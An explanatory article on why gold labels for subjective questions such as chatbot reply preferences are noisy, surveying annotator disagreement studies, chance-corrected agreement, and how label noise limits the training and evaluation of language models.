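# Noisy gold labels on subjective questions: why human annotations can lose to a model's own consistent labels

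## Gold labels on questions without a checkable answer

Developers use answers from people to train and grade language models. Many of the questions have no checkable answer. For example, people disagree about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, and no later event will show who was right. A dataset still has to record one answer as correct, which researchers call the *gold label*. They call a person or model that assigns labels an *annotator*.

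*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical item from Alpaca, a collection of instructions to a chatbot and replies from language models. A user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Reply A says the puzzle is done and attached. Reply B explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9 by 9 grid and that the first step is to look for empty cells and fill in numbers. The task is to judge whether the claim that A is more helpful and harmless than B is true or false.

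Neither reply contains a puzzle, at least in the example as shown. Readers who mind A's false promise of an attachment will prefer B, while those who find B's lecture irrelevant may prefer A because it at least responds to the request. Both groups can defend their choice, and it is hard to think of an observation that would change either group's mind.

Answers are easier to check in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In one item, Arnel has ten equally full boxes of pencils. A proposed solution multiplies 5 by 8 to find the 40 pencils he shared with friends, adds 10, and divides the resulting 50 by ten boxes to get 5 per box. The gold label still depends partly on judgement, because Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps against the dataset's own. But anyone who doubts the label can redo the arithmetic and show if it is wrong, whereas on the sudoku item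 they can only add another opinion.

### Where gold labels come from

A label is gold if a dataset treats it as correct, wherever it came from. It may record an outcome, follow from a proof or calculation, or come from a rule. It may also be an expert's verdict, one crowd worker's vote, or the *majority label*, the label that most of the item's annotators chose.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, collect cases that show how much these routes leave to choice. A team cataloguing fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact. This is about as close as labelling gets to recording an outcome, but some fresh craters without an earlier photograph were probably labelled "not fresh". A widely used mushroom dataset took its labels from experts, through a field guide, and then applied a rule that labelled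 mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous". The dataset no longer shows which ones those were. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with themselves on a second look. For ImageNet, a large image collection, some 49,000 crowd workers from 167 countries judged whether pictures showed a given thing, and a picture stayed in if enough of them agreed.

Högberg and colleagues conclude from such cases that every ground truth is a human construction, one of several that the same task could have had. That seems right but incomplete, because labels differ greatly in whether later evidence could correct them. An older photograph could settle the label on a crater, but no comparable evidence could settle the label on the two sudoku replies.

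Alpaca is at the crowd end of this range. Its human votes appear to come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 25 cents a pair to pick the better of two replies. In the data Wen and colleagues used, each training item has one person's vote, and each test item has the majority label of four people. Repeated votes are scarce because they are expensive. *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation toolkit that uses AlpacaFarm's instructions, has about 20,000 human preferences, but only about 2,500 of them come from four people labeling the same 650 examples.

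### What "ground truth" can mean

Researchers often call gold labels "ground truth". On a question like the sudoku one, the phrase can mean a hidden fact that annotators perceive imperfectly, the view of a stated population, or a convention set by written rules. What would make a label wrong depends on which meaning is intended.

Suppose there is a hidden fact. Then one reply really is better, and annotators are somewhat unreliable instruments for detecting it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the standard way of writing this from survey research and psychometrics:

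$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the error. With categories such as true and false, the sum describes an underlying leaning that makes one label or the other more probable. $\mu$ has no subscript for the annotator, so each item has one true label, the same for everybody. One of their examples is the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth." Someone who marks it true on one occasion and false on another made a mistake on one of those occasions, and further votes will help to reveal it.

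The same framework can let the truth vary between people:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The new term $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable difference in how annotator $i$ reads item $j$. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who each judge twice whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One answers yes both times, the other answers no both times, and each stands by the answer on later review, so neither answer is a slip. Many such annotators' answers can still be averaged, but where the $\delta$ terms are large, the average mostly describes the annotators rather than the item.

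On the population reading, the researcher wants labels that describe the annotators. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) adopts this reading explicitly. For a purely subjective matter, it treats the crowd's average judgement as the definition of the ground truth, whereas for a factual matter that average would be evidence of it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this kind of labelling *descriptive*. Like a survey, it requires the makers of the dataset to name a population and sample enough of it, which few have the resources to do. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. On this reading, a single vote is a sample of one from the population, so it isn't a mistake even when most people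 would disagree with it.

It is hard to say whose preferences the Alpaca votes represent. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 workers and kept the 16 who matched the researchers' own annotations more than 70% of the time. This screening makes sense if the questions have right answers that careless workers miss. It is an odd way to survey what users want, because it can remove people for an unusual opinion as easily as for carelessness.

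A convention is the easiest of the three to check labels against. Röttger and colleagues call labelling by convention *prescriptive*. Annotators apply the one view set out in a *codebook*, their written instructions, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs labels like these to enforce its own content policy. A label is wrong if it departs from the codebook, and when annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap.

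To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Their agreement, meaning how often independent annotators give the same item the same label, averaged 73.9%. A second group, with a detailed codebook, reached 93.7%. A control group received the codebook group's question and a short definition of hate speech, and managed only 72.5%, so it was apparently the detail of the rules that mattered and not the wording of the question. (Some of this agreement is luck, for which Krippendorff's alpha, a common statistic, corrects.)

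High agreement under a codebook shows that people can apply it, but not that it captures anything people outside the project would recognise. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how UCLA researchers who pursued agreement on categories of television violence ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action crime show.

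The Alpaca votes fit none of these readings cleanly. Under the AlpacaFarm guideline, annotators consider whether a reply is helpful, natural and accurate, then which reply they prefer aesthetically, and finally decide "based on your own preference". Accuracy is usually a matter of fact, but the last instruction lets annotators follow their own taste. The guideline also does not list harm as a consideration, while the claim Wen and colleagues give their models is about being "helpful and harmless", so the annotators and the models answer slightly different questions. Röttger and colleagues warn against this kind of dataset, which neither surveys opinion properly nor encodes one rule.

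People who use such data make their own assumptions about whether a true label exists. Wen and colleagues describe helpfulness and harmlessness as concepts that even humans struggle to grasp, which makes most sense if there is a hidden fact to grasp. Kraus and Kroll, by contrast, argue that no single true label exists for tasks in which annotators must draw on their own background and beliefs, and that researchers should record disagreement between annotators.

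### How models learn from labels

A *base model* is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. Its training text will have covered both sudoku and what people find helpful, but nobody has trained it to judge replies on request. For Alpaca, Wen and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights).

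A *demonstration* is a labelled example for the model to learn from. On Alpaca it consists of a query, two replies, the claim that one is more helpful and harmless, and the label "True" or "False".

In *few-shot prompting*, a developer places several demonstrations in the prompt before a new item, and the model continues the pattern by supplying a label. The model's weights don't change. Wen and colleagues fitted 160 Alpaca demonstrations into one prompt, which they call many-shot prompting.

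*Fine-tuning* trains the model on the demonstrations, adjusting its weights to make the recorded labels more probable. Wen and colleagues made three passes through the demonstrations in their experiments. After fine-tuning, the model can label new items without demonstrations in the prompt.

A *reward model* scores replies as a stand-in for human approval. Dubois and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a language model as a classifier on votes between pairs of replies. They then used its scores to select good replies or to train a chatbot to write higher-scoring ones, so the chatbot could learn any quirk in the votes.

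### Training labels and test labels

Labels are used both to train a model and to test it on items kept out of training. Accuracy on Alpaca, for example, is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. *Label noise*, the mismatch between recorded labels and the answers they are meant to record, can harm either training or testing, but in different ways.

Noise in training labels can make the model itself worse. Dubois and colleagues tested this with simulated votes from language models, which they flipped at random at rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. They trained a reward model on each set of votes and used it to pick the best of $n$ candidate replies. With no votes flipped, the chosen replies beat those of a reference model more often as $n$ grew. With 25% flipped, the win rate rose and then fell. A noisy reward model scores some replies too highly, and it is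 more likely to pick one of them when there are more candidates. The fall didn't appear at the lower rates, so training tolerates some random noise. Reward models trained on real human votes showed the same rise and fall.

Label noise in testing makes the evaluation less reliable without changing the model. Dubois and colleagues left the random flips out of their evaluation, reasoning that uniform noise does not change the ranking of models, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose that a quarter of the test labels on a true-or-false task are wrong at random. A model that is right on 90% of items then scores $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$, and one that is right on 80% scores 65%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from ten points to five, so it takes more test items to distinguish the gap from chance.

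The calculation assumes that the errors don't lean one way. If they do, the ranking can change. Annotators in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer reply 62% of the time, and replies with lists 69% of the time. If length alone doesn't make a reply more helpful, a test built from such votes rewards a model that has learned to prefer longer replies and penalizes one that judges better. (If the ground truth is just what this population likes, the preference for length isn't an error.) Either way, a model trained on human votes should have an advantage on a test made of human votes, because the voters' habits shape both.

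Wen and colleagues found that on Alpaca, a model trained on its own labels scored 68.0% and one trained on human votes scored 65.5%, even though the test labels also came from human votes.

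## Why annotators disagree

On Alpaca, a model loses a point whenever its answer differs from the majority choice of four voters. How much that counts against the model depends on why the voters disagree. A dissenting vote may be a mistake, or it may accurately reflect that the voter wanted something else from a reply, in which case the gold label leaves out a real preference. Researchers who have reviewed disagreements item by item have found both, and several causes in between.

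### Causes, and which of them are errors

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators pairs of sentences and asked whether the second is true, false or undecided if the first is true. This task is called natural language inference, and its labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. In one pair, the first sentence says that people made little effort to convert the locals, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators marked a contradiction, but one also marked an entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest the speaker does not understand. That explanation is unrelated to the sentences, and perhaps the annotator meant it for another item. When the annotators reviewed it at least a month later, all four rejected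 it, including the one who wrote it. A label like this is an error whatever one takes the ground truth to be.

Annotators sometimes disagree because an item allows two readings. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled short campaign messages from a laboratory election game by whether they criticised the opponent. One candidate wrote that this was the best offer possible, and that anyone who gave more would have to sacrifice themselves, which they wouldn't. That could be a jibe at selfish rivals or just a claim that nobody can afford a higher offer. The labelling rule seems clear, since the three annotators split on only about two of the 100 messages. Unless someone can ask the candidate what this message meant, an annotator who picks either reading has not made a mistake.

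Annotators can disagree about a clear text when the codebook is underspecified. In another task, annotators decided whether United Nations speeches framed climate change as an international security threat. The codebook listed "existential harm" without a link to security institutions as a borderline case but didn't say how to label it. One contested passage describes environmental damage threatening the survival of the people of the Maldives and the existence of their country. The passage is clear, but the codebook allows either a "yes" or a "no".

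Annotators may also lack the expertise for a task. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 students of linguistics and translation sort sentences from TED talks by the evaluation they express: a feeling, a moral judgement of a person, or an appreciation of a thing. The students did not reach high agreement even after practising in class for a semester. None of them was a native English speaker, and the categories overlap (praise for a "brilliant talk" is also praise for the speaker). Imamovic and colleagues used one experienced linguist's labels as gold, so any student label that differed from the linguist's counted as an error. That is reasonable if other experts would choose the same labels, but one expert's labels can't show whether they would. In an earlier project they describe, two annotators also disagreed often over these categories,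 and both had plausible reasons, so some of the students' apparent errors may come from the categories.

Finally, annotators have different values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks a chatbot for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The chatbot objects to physical discipline in one reply and lists some methods in the other. Two annotators can understand both replies and still disagree about how to treat animals, or about whether a chatbot should correct its users' morals. More care or training would not resolve their disagreement. If a written policy specified which reply to prefer, a dissenting vote would count as an error, but the annotator could still hold the same opinion.

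It is hard to tell from the votes alone which of these causes is behind a disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether six features of a text, including its length, rare words, hedges and negations, predict disagreement. Only length was clearly associated with disagreement, and only with disagreement among people. They conjecture that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the particular coding rule. The Maldives passage fits this idea, since it would be easy to label if the question were whether climate change harms islands.

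### Agreement corrected for chance

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Two annotators who answer "no" to almost everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of labels on the same item that differ. $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if someone dealt the same labels out to the items at random. With yes-or-no labels,

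$$D_e = \frac{2\, n_{\text{yes}}\, n_{\text{no}}}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels in total. This is the chance that two labels drawn from the whole pile differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as chance would have it, and negative when they disagree more than that.

Suppose two annotators label 20 texts and disagree on three of them. Their raw agreement is 85%, so $D_o = 0.15$. Alpha then depends on how common the category is:

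| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Split | "Yes" labels | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common category | 8 | 9 | 3 | 19 of 40 | 0.512 | 0.71 |
| Rare category | 1 | 16 | 3 | 5 of 40 | 0.224 | 0.33 |

For the rare category, $D_e = 2 \times 5 \times 35 / (40 \times 39) = 0.224$ and $\alpha = 1 - 0.15/0.224 = 0.33$. Dealing the labels out at random would already give 78% agreement, so 85% is only a small improvement. The annotators agreed on just one of the four texts that at least one of them labeled "yes".

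Alpha is also unstable when a category is rare. In the second row, changing one of the 40 labels can move it to anywhere between −0.08 and 0.62. A low alpha may therefore reflect a contested concept or just a rare one in a small sample. Checking the raw agreement and the share of "yes" labels can help show which.

### Fourteen political science tasks

Nakamura and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison of how people and language models disagree. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added the study of climate speeches as a deliberately hard case. For each study they chose one yes-or-no concept and drew 100 texts at random. The three of them, PhD students with training in political science, then labelled the texts independently. So did 13 language models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), with the same codebooks. Agreement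 among the three people varied enormously:

| Concept | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.869 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | 0.745 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.734 | 88.0% |
| Finance | 0.639 | 86.0% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.460 | 84.7% |
| Climate security | 0.431 | 87.3% |
| Gun control | 0.411 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.392 | 88.7% |
| Fund allocation | 0.382 | 85.3% |
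| Commercial issues | 0.372 | 90.0% |
| Art of rulership | 0.363 | 75.3% |
| Adversary domestic politics | 0.266 | 64.0% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.224 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.022 | 53.3% |

Rare categories explain some of the low alpha values. On climate security, Western dysfunction, fund allocation and commercial issues, fewer than 14% of labels were "yes", so alpha stayed below 0.45 although raw agreement exceeded 85%. Rarity doesn't explain the low alpha for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches, where raw agreement was barely above one half and no better than chance. In one speech that annotators disagreed on, a minister thanks a member for her effective campaign and promises a review of the evidence. The annotators had to decide whether such routine courtesies are emotive.

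The models agreed with people more on tasks where people agreed more with one another. On the seven tasks with alpha above 0.4, the human average was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven tasks, the human average fell to 0.28, and those same models fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. On these harder tasks, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. This could happen if people make occasional mistakes and the models make fewer, since an annotator who makes no mistakes will match a careless one more often than two careless annotators match each other. With just seven tasks, though, this is only a possible explanation.

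Nakamura and colleagues tested whether people and models disagree over the same texts by holding out one human annotator at a time. They called a text clear if the other two annotators agreed on it and ambiguous if they split, then measured how often the models matched the held-out annotator. The match rate fell from 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones in the seven higher-agreement tasks, and from 0.81 to 0.65 in the lower-agreement tasks.

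The true difference is probably larger. With only two labels, when two annotators split, the third annotator's label is always the majority label, so 0.66 is how often models match the majority when people divide two to one. On those texts, a model would match a randomly chosen annotator only about 55% of the time. The "clear" group includes some texts on which the held-out annotator was the lone dissenter, and these lower its figure.

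Models also disagreed with one another on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. On the higher-agreement tasks, it averaged 0.075 where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. A value of 0.250 is roughly what results when two of 13 models differ from the rest. On the lower-agreement tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Some individual models were also inconsistent on the texts that split the humans. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled every text ten times, it changed its label at least once on 41% of these texts and on 11% of the others. Other models, such as Google's Gemma 3, hardly changed their labels on either group.

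These results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and codebooks rather than the habits of particular annotators. The contested texts may still have right answers, because a hard question with a right answer would also divide people and models. To test whether expertise settles such cases, Nakamura and colleagues recruited two specialists for climate security and three for fiscal policy, and gave each 20 texts. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Five specialists is a small sample, but lack of expertise seems a poor explanation for the disagreement on these two tasks. A fuller codebook helped on the one task where the researchers tried it, which suggests that gaps in the rules cause some of the disagreement.

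The 165 crowd workers, all in the United States, each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half were the texts with the most agreement among models, and half were those with the least. The workers also disagreed more on the contested half (0.38 against 0.24 on the same measure). They were less reliable than the models on these texts. Their alpha with the three researchers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models, and the models came closer to the researchers in 11 of the 14 tasks. On the easy texts that the specialists also labelled, pairs of crowd workers agreed only 60% of the time. Since the specialists found these texts easy, the disagreement probably came from carelessness or trouble with the codebook rather than from the texts, even though every worker had passed attention checks. Three workers gave the same answer to all 20 texts. Workers' education, political knowledge and news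 reading did not reliably predict how well they agreed with the researchers.

The main weakness of the study is its human benchmark. The three annotators had no training for the individual tasks, held no trial round and never discussed hard cases. A trained team would probably agree with each other more often, so models that match these three annotators might not match such a team. The annotators were also the study's authors and knew its hypotheses. They had reconstructed most of the codebooks from published articles using drafts by GPT-5.5, which may have given that model an advantage as an annotator.

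Nakamura and colleagues seem to be fairly typical annotators, at least where a comparison is possible. In three studies, they disagreed with the original annotators no more than they disagreed with each other. When they used the original codebooks for two other studies, their agreement (alpha) was 0.51 and 0.55, compared with 0.45 and 0.56 for the original annotators.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

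Researchers have traditionally removed disagreement by taking the majority label, having annotators discuss an item until they converge, or dropping the item. The first release of HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, left out samples with high disagreement. There are good reasons to do this, since annotators make mistakes and most training methods need one label per item. Using the majority label also makes labels easier to reproduce. In the 14 tasks, the models' alpha was on average 0.08 higher with the majority label than with individual annotators. But alpha would also rise if the outvoted annotator had a defensible reading, so the gain doesn't show that the majority was right.

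Other researchers treat disagreement as information about the item being labelled. According to Nakamura and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that disagreement among attentive people can reveal ambiguity in a text or task. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trace the same idea through later work on language inference. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers relabel nearly 500 items and concluded that the disagreement could not be dismissed as noise. Plank (2022) introduced the term *human label variation*, which does not imply that someone must be wrong.

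The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 votes per item. On one item, 72 people chose entailment, 25 chose neutral and 3 chose contradiction. The 3 votes for contradiction could easily be slips, but the 25 for neutral are much harder to explain that way, because people would have to slip about eight times as often towards neutral as towards contradiction. If those 25 people had a reason for their choice, a gold label of "entailment" leaves out a second acceptable answer.

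Others reply that some disagreement is plain error, and that calling it variation protects bad labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept this and try to separate the two. Their four annotators, who were master's students and the paper's first author, labelled 500 ChaosNLI items, giving an item several labels if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month after the first round, each annotator saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as legitimate variation if at least one annotator who gave it stands by their own explanation, even when the others disagree, and as an error otherwise.

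By this test, 188 of the 500 items had at least one erroneous label. Agreement rose from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead removed those that most of the other annotators had rejected. But removing errors left plenty of disagreement. After the annotators withdrew their own mistakes, the items still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8.

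These proportions won't carry over to an ordinary dataset, because the items were chosen from a pool on which earlier annotators had already disagreed. Part of the rise in alpha is also built into the method, particularly the step to 0.69, since deleting labels that the other annotators reject is bound to increase agreement. The definition of error is also imperfect, because it relies on annotators withdrawing their own labels. In one item, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the question is whether inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked a contradiction and later withdrew it, so it counts as an error, although two of the other three thought the explanation made sense. Conversely, a wrong label doesn't count as an error if its annotator stands by it. Still, a second round can show whether an annotator who differs from the others would do so again, which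 a single round can't. Chew and colleagues chose the same data to test their measurement framework for this reason.

VariErr also allows a test of majority voting's assumption that an unpopular label is probably wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI voters had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in 100 picked at random. When they instead ranked labels by how often the other annotators endorsed their explanations in the second round, the bottom 100 contained 47 errors. Unpopularity is thus some evidence of error, but most of the unpopular labels had an annotator who still stood by them, and the annotators' judgements of the explanations were a better guide to errors than the vote counts.

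### Disagreement over which reply is better

The preference votes that train chatbots lack even the something-like-a-logical standard that language inference has. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of these votes, both built mostly on requests from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

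They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares overlap:

| Class | What divides annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
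| Style | Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Four kinds of dispute over refusing | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors | False or broken replies | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, a chatbot gave one reply of 356 words and another of 53 when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. AlpacaFarm's annotators tended to prefer longer replies overall, but a group with that average can include people who consistently want short ones. Annotators can also disagree when a request has several readings, such as an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One reply describes such a server, while the other acts as one and shows a command prompt.

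Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement in these datasets comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, with factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influencing over 75% of it. The taxonomy makes this plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for VariErr because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators for reasons or having them vote again. Many pairs of replies differ in length, but length may not have decided the vote. The "errors" class also refers to errors in the replies. An annotator who prefers a reply because they missed a false statement in it has made a mistake too, so 14% and 24% of the disputes may involve some annotator error. In some of these disputes, though, both annotators may have seen the false statement and weighed it differently.

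The usual training method handles disagreement badly, even if personal preference explains only half of it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the majority labels and found that the models favoured one reply about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote did not fix this. A chatbot trained with such a reward model learns one group's taste as if everyone shared it.

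The votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show which pairs annotators disagree on, but Alpaca's training items have only one vote each, so nobody can tell from the data whether a voter made a mistake or likes short replies.

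## How low agreement turns into label error

Repeated votes on the same items can show roughly how often voters make mistakes. For votes like Alpaca's, the best evidence is the set of about 650 examples in *AlpacaEval* that have four human votes each. *AlpacaEval* checked each vote against the majority of the other three. They matched 65.7% of the time, while a coin flip would match 50% of the time.

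The majority of three is sometimes wrong, so a correct vote can fail to match it and an incorrect vote can match it. The 65.7% figure is therefore not the share of human votes that are right. Telling these cases apart requires assumptions about how errors arise. The calculation below starts from AlpacaEval's figure, but neither the calculation nor the accuracies and ceilings later derived from it are AlpacaEval's own.

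### Estimating the accuracy of one vote

Suppose every item has one right answer, and each annotator gives that answer with probability $q$, independently of the others. It helps to work with the annotator's edge over a coin flip:

$$d = 2q - 1$$

The edge is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

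$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \frac{1 + d^2}{2}$$

More generally, two labellers with edges $a$ and $b$ and independent errors agree with probability $(1+ab)/2$.

A majority of three is right when all three voters are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$. In terms of edges, the majority acts like a single labeller with a larger edge $D$:

$$D = \frac{3d - d^3}{2}, \qquad P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{1 + D}{2}$$

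The chance that one vote matches the majority of three others is therefore

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + dD}{2}$$

Setting this to 0.657 gives $dD = 0.314$, so $d$ is about 0.476. A single vote is then right about 74% of the time, and a majority of three about 83% of the time. Two voters would agree on only 61% of items. If the two labels are equally common, alpha is about $d^2$, or 0.23, which is close to the lowest values among the political science tasks.

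These estimates have some sampling error because they come from only 650 examples. Within two standard errors, $q$ could be from about 0.71 to 0.76, and the majority's accuracy from about 80% to 86%.

The accuracy of the majority label also limits what a test can measure. The *ceiling* is the score a perfect labeller could expect on a test set with noisy labels. If 17% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect labeller will disagree with those 17% and score 83%.

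Alpaca's test items have four votes, but the fourth doesn't raise the ceiling if a coin flip settles ties. It can change the result only when the first three voters split two to one and the fourth joins the minority, creating a tie. This happens to correct and incorrect majorities equally often, so the gains and losses cancel. The fourth vote does reveal ties, though, and dropping the tied items from a test set raises the ceiling on the rest to about 93% under these assumptions.

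Odd numbers of votes do help, though each additional pair adds less than the previous one:

| Votes per item | Accuracy of the majority label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 7 | 92% |
| 9 | 94% |

The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm can be used to check the formulas. Dubois and colleagues found that one vote from their pool of language models differed from the majority of three others 26% of the time. They then flipped a quarter of the votes at random, which halves each vote's edge over chance. The formulas predict that this raises the disagreement rate to 43%, which matches the measured rate. This confirms that the formulas handle random flips correctly, but it hardly tests the assumption that all items are equally hard, because the rate would have risen to 42% if some items had been perfectly clear and the rest pure guesswork.

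### Some items are harder than others

That assumption is false for preference votes. Some pairs in AlpacaFarm differed only in punctuation or by a few characters, and Dubois and colleagues told workers to mark one reply in these pairs as "slightly better." Workers chose that option in about 18% of votes, although they were asked to use it as little as possible. The researchers counted these votes like any others.

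Consider an extreme alternative in which 31% of items are so clear that everyone gives the same answer, while voters flip coins on the rest. A single vote would match the majority of three others on all of the clear items and on half of the coin flips:

$$0.314 + \frac{0.686}{2} = 0.657$$

This is again 65.7%, so AlpacaEval's figure fits both accounts. Under this one, though, no labeller could beat 65.7% on the test, because nobody can predict the majority of three coin flips. Extra votes would not raise that limit, since the majority of nine coin flips is just as random. It would also be odd to call most of the disagreement error, because there would be no right answer.

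The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half the items are coin flips, and on the other half 85% of voters favour the same reply. This also gives a match rate of 65.7%, with a ceiling of 72%. For a given match rate, the ceiling is highest when all items are equally hard, because every item then has a lean that a majority vote can reveal, and lowest when the disagreement is concentrated on items with no lean. If voters on the same item are independent of one another, the ceiling on a test like this is therefore between 66% and 83%.

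How four votes divide would help to narrow this range:

| Assumption | 4–0 | 3–1 | 2–2 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally hard | 30% | 47% | 22% | 83% |
| Half coin flips, half with 85% on one side | 33% | 44% | 23% | 72% |
| 31% clear, the rest coin flips | 40% | 34% | 26% | 66% |

AlpacaEval's individual votes are public, so anyone can count how annotators split on each item. A sample of 650 items is easily enough to distinguish a unanimity rate of 30% from 40%, but barely enough to distinguish 30% from 33%. Even a good count may therefore leave the ceiling uncertain by about ten points.

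GPT-4's results are some evidence against the most extreme case. With AlpacaEval's own prompt, it matched the majority of three people 69.2% of the time, which should not be possible if the ceiling is 65.7%. However, the difference is only about two standard errors. AlpacaEval also compared many prompts on these same votes, which tends to make the best one look better than it is. A plainer GPT-4 prompt scored 66.9%, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 65.7%.

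A score on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. If Alpaca's test labels are similar to these, the models that scored 65.5% and 68.0% there may have been well below that maximum or already at it.

### What noise costs in training

Noisy training labels are less limiting than noisy test labels, because a learner can average over many examples. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) works out how many examples this takes. In their illustration, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers' luggage, but sometimes misses a smuggler's stash or blames an innocent traveller whose bag somebody else has used. Each search gives the wrong label with the same probability, below one half, and the errors are independent.

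The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share $e$ of items. It disagrees with the recorded label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

$$e\,q + (1-e)(1-q) = (1-q) + e\,d$$

If $q$ is 0.74, the true rule ($e = 0$) disagrees with 26% of labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with about 31%. With clean labels, the two rules would disagree with 0% and 10%, so noise reduces the difference between them from ten points to just under five.

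The number of examples in Angluin and Laird's bound grows as $1/d^2$, so telling apart two rates that are half as far apart takes about four times as many examples. For AlpacaEval's voters, $1/0.476^2 \approx 4.4$, so a learner needs about 4.4 times as many single votes as clean labels. By this measure, the 160 demonstrations that fit into an Alpaca prompt are equivalent to about 36 clean ones.

This factor is only a rough guide for language models. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than a learner needs. It also assumes that the learner chooses from a finite list of rules, which a language model does not do. A language model also starts with a good deal of knowledge about what people find helpful, so it may need fewer labels of either kind.

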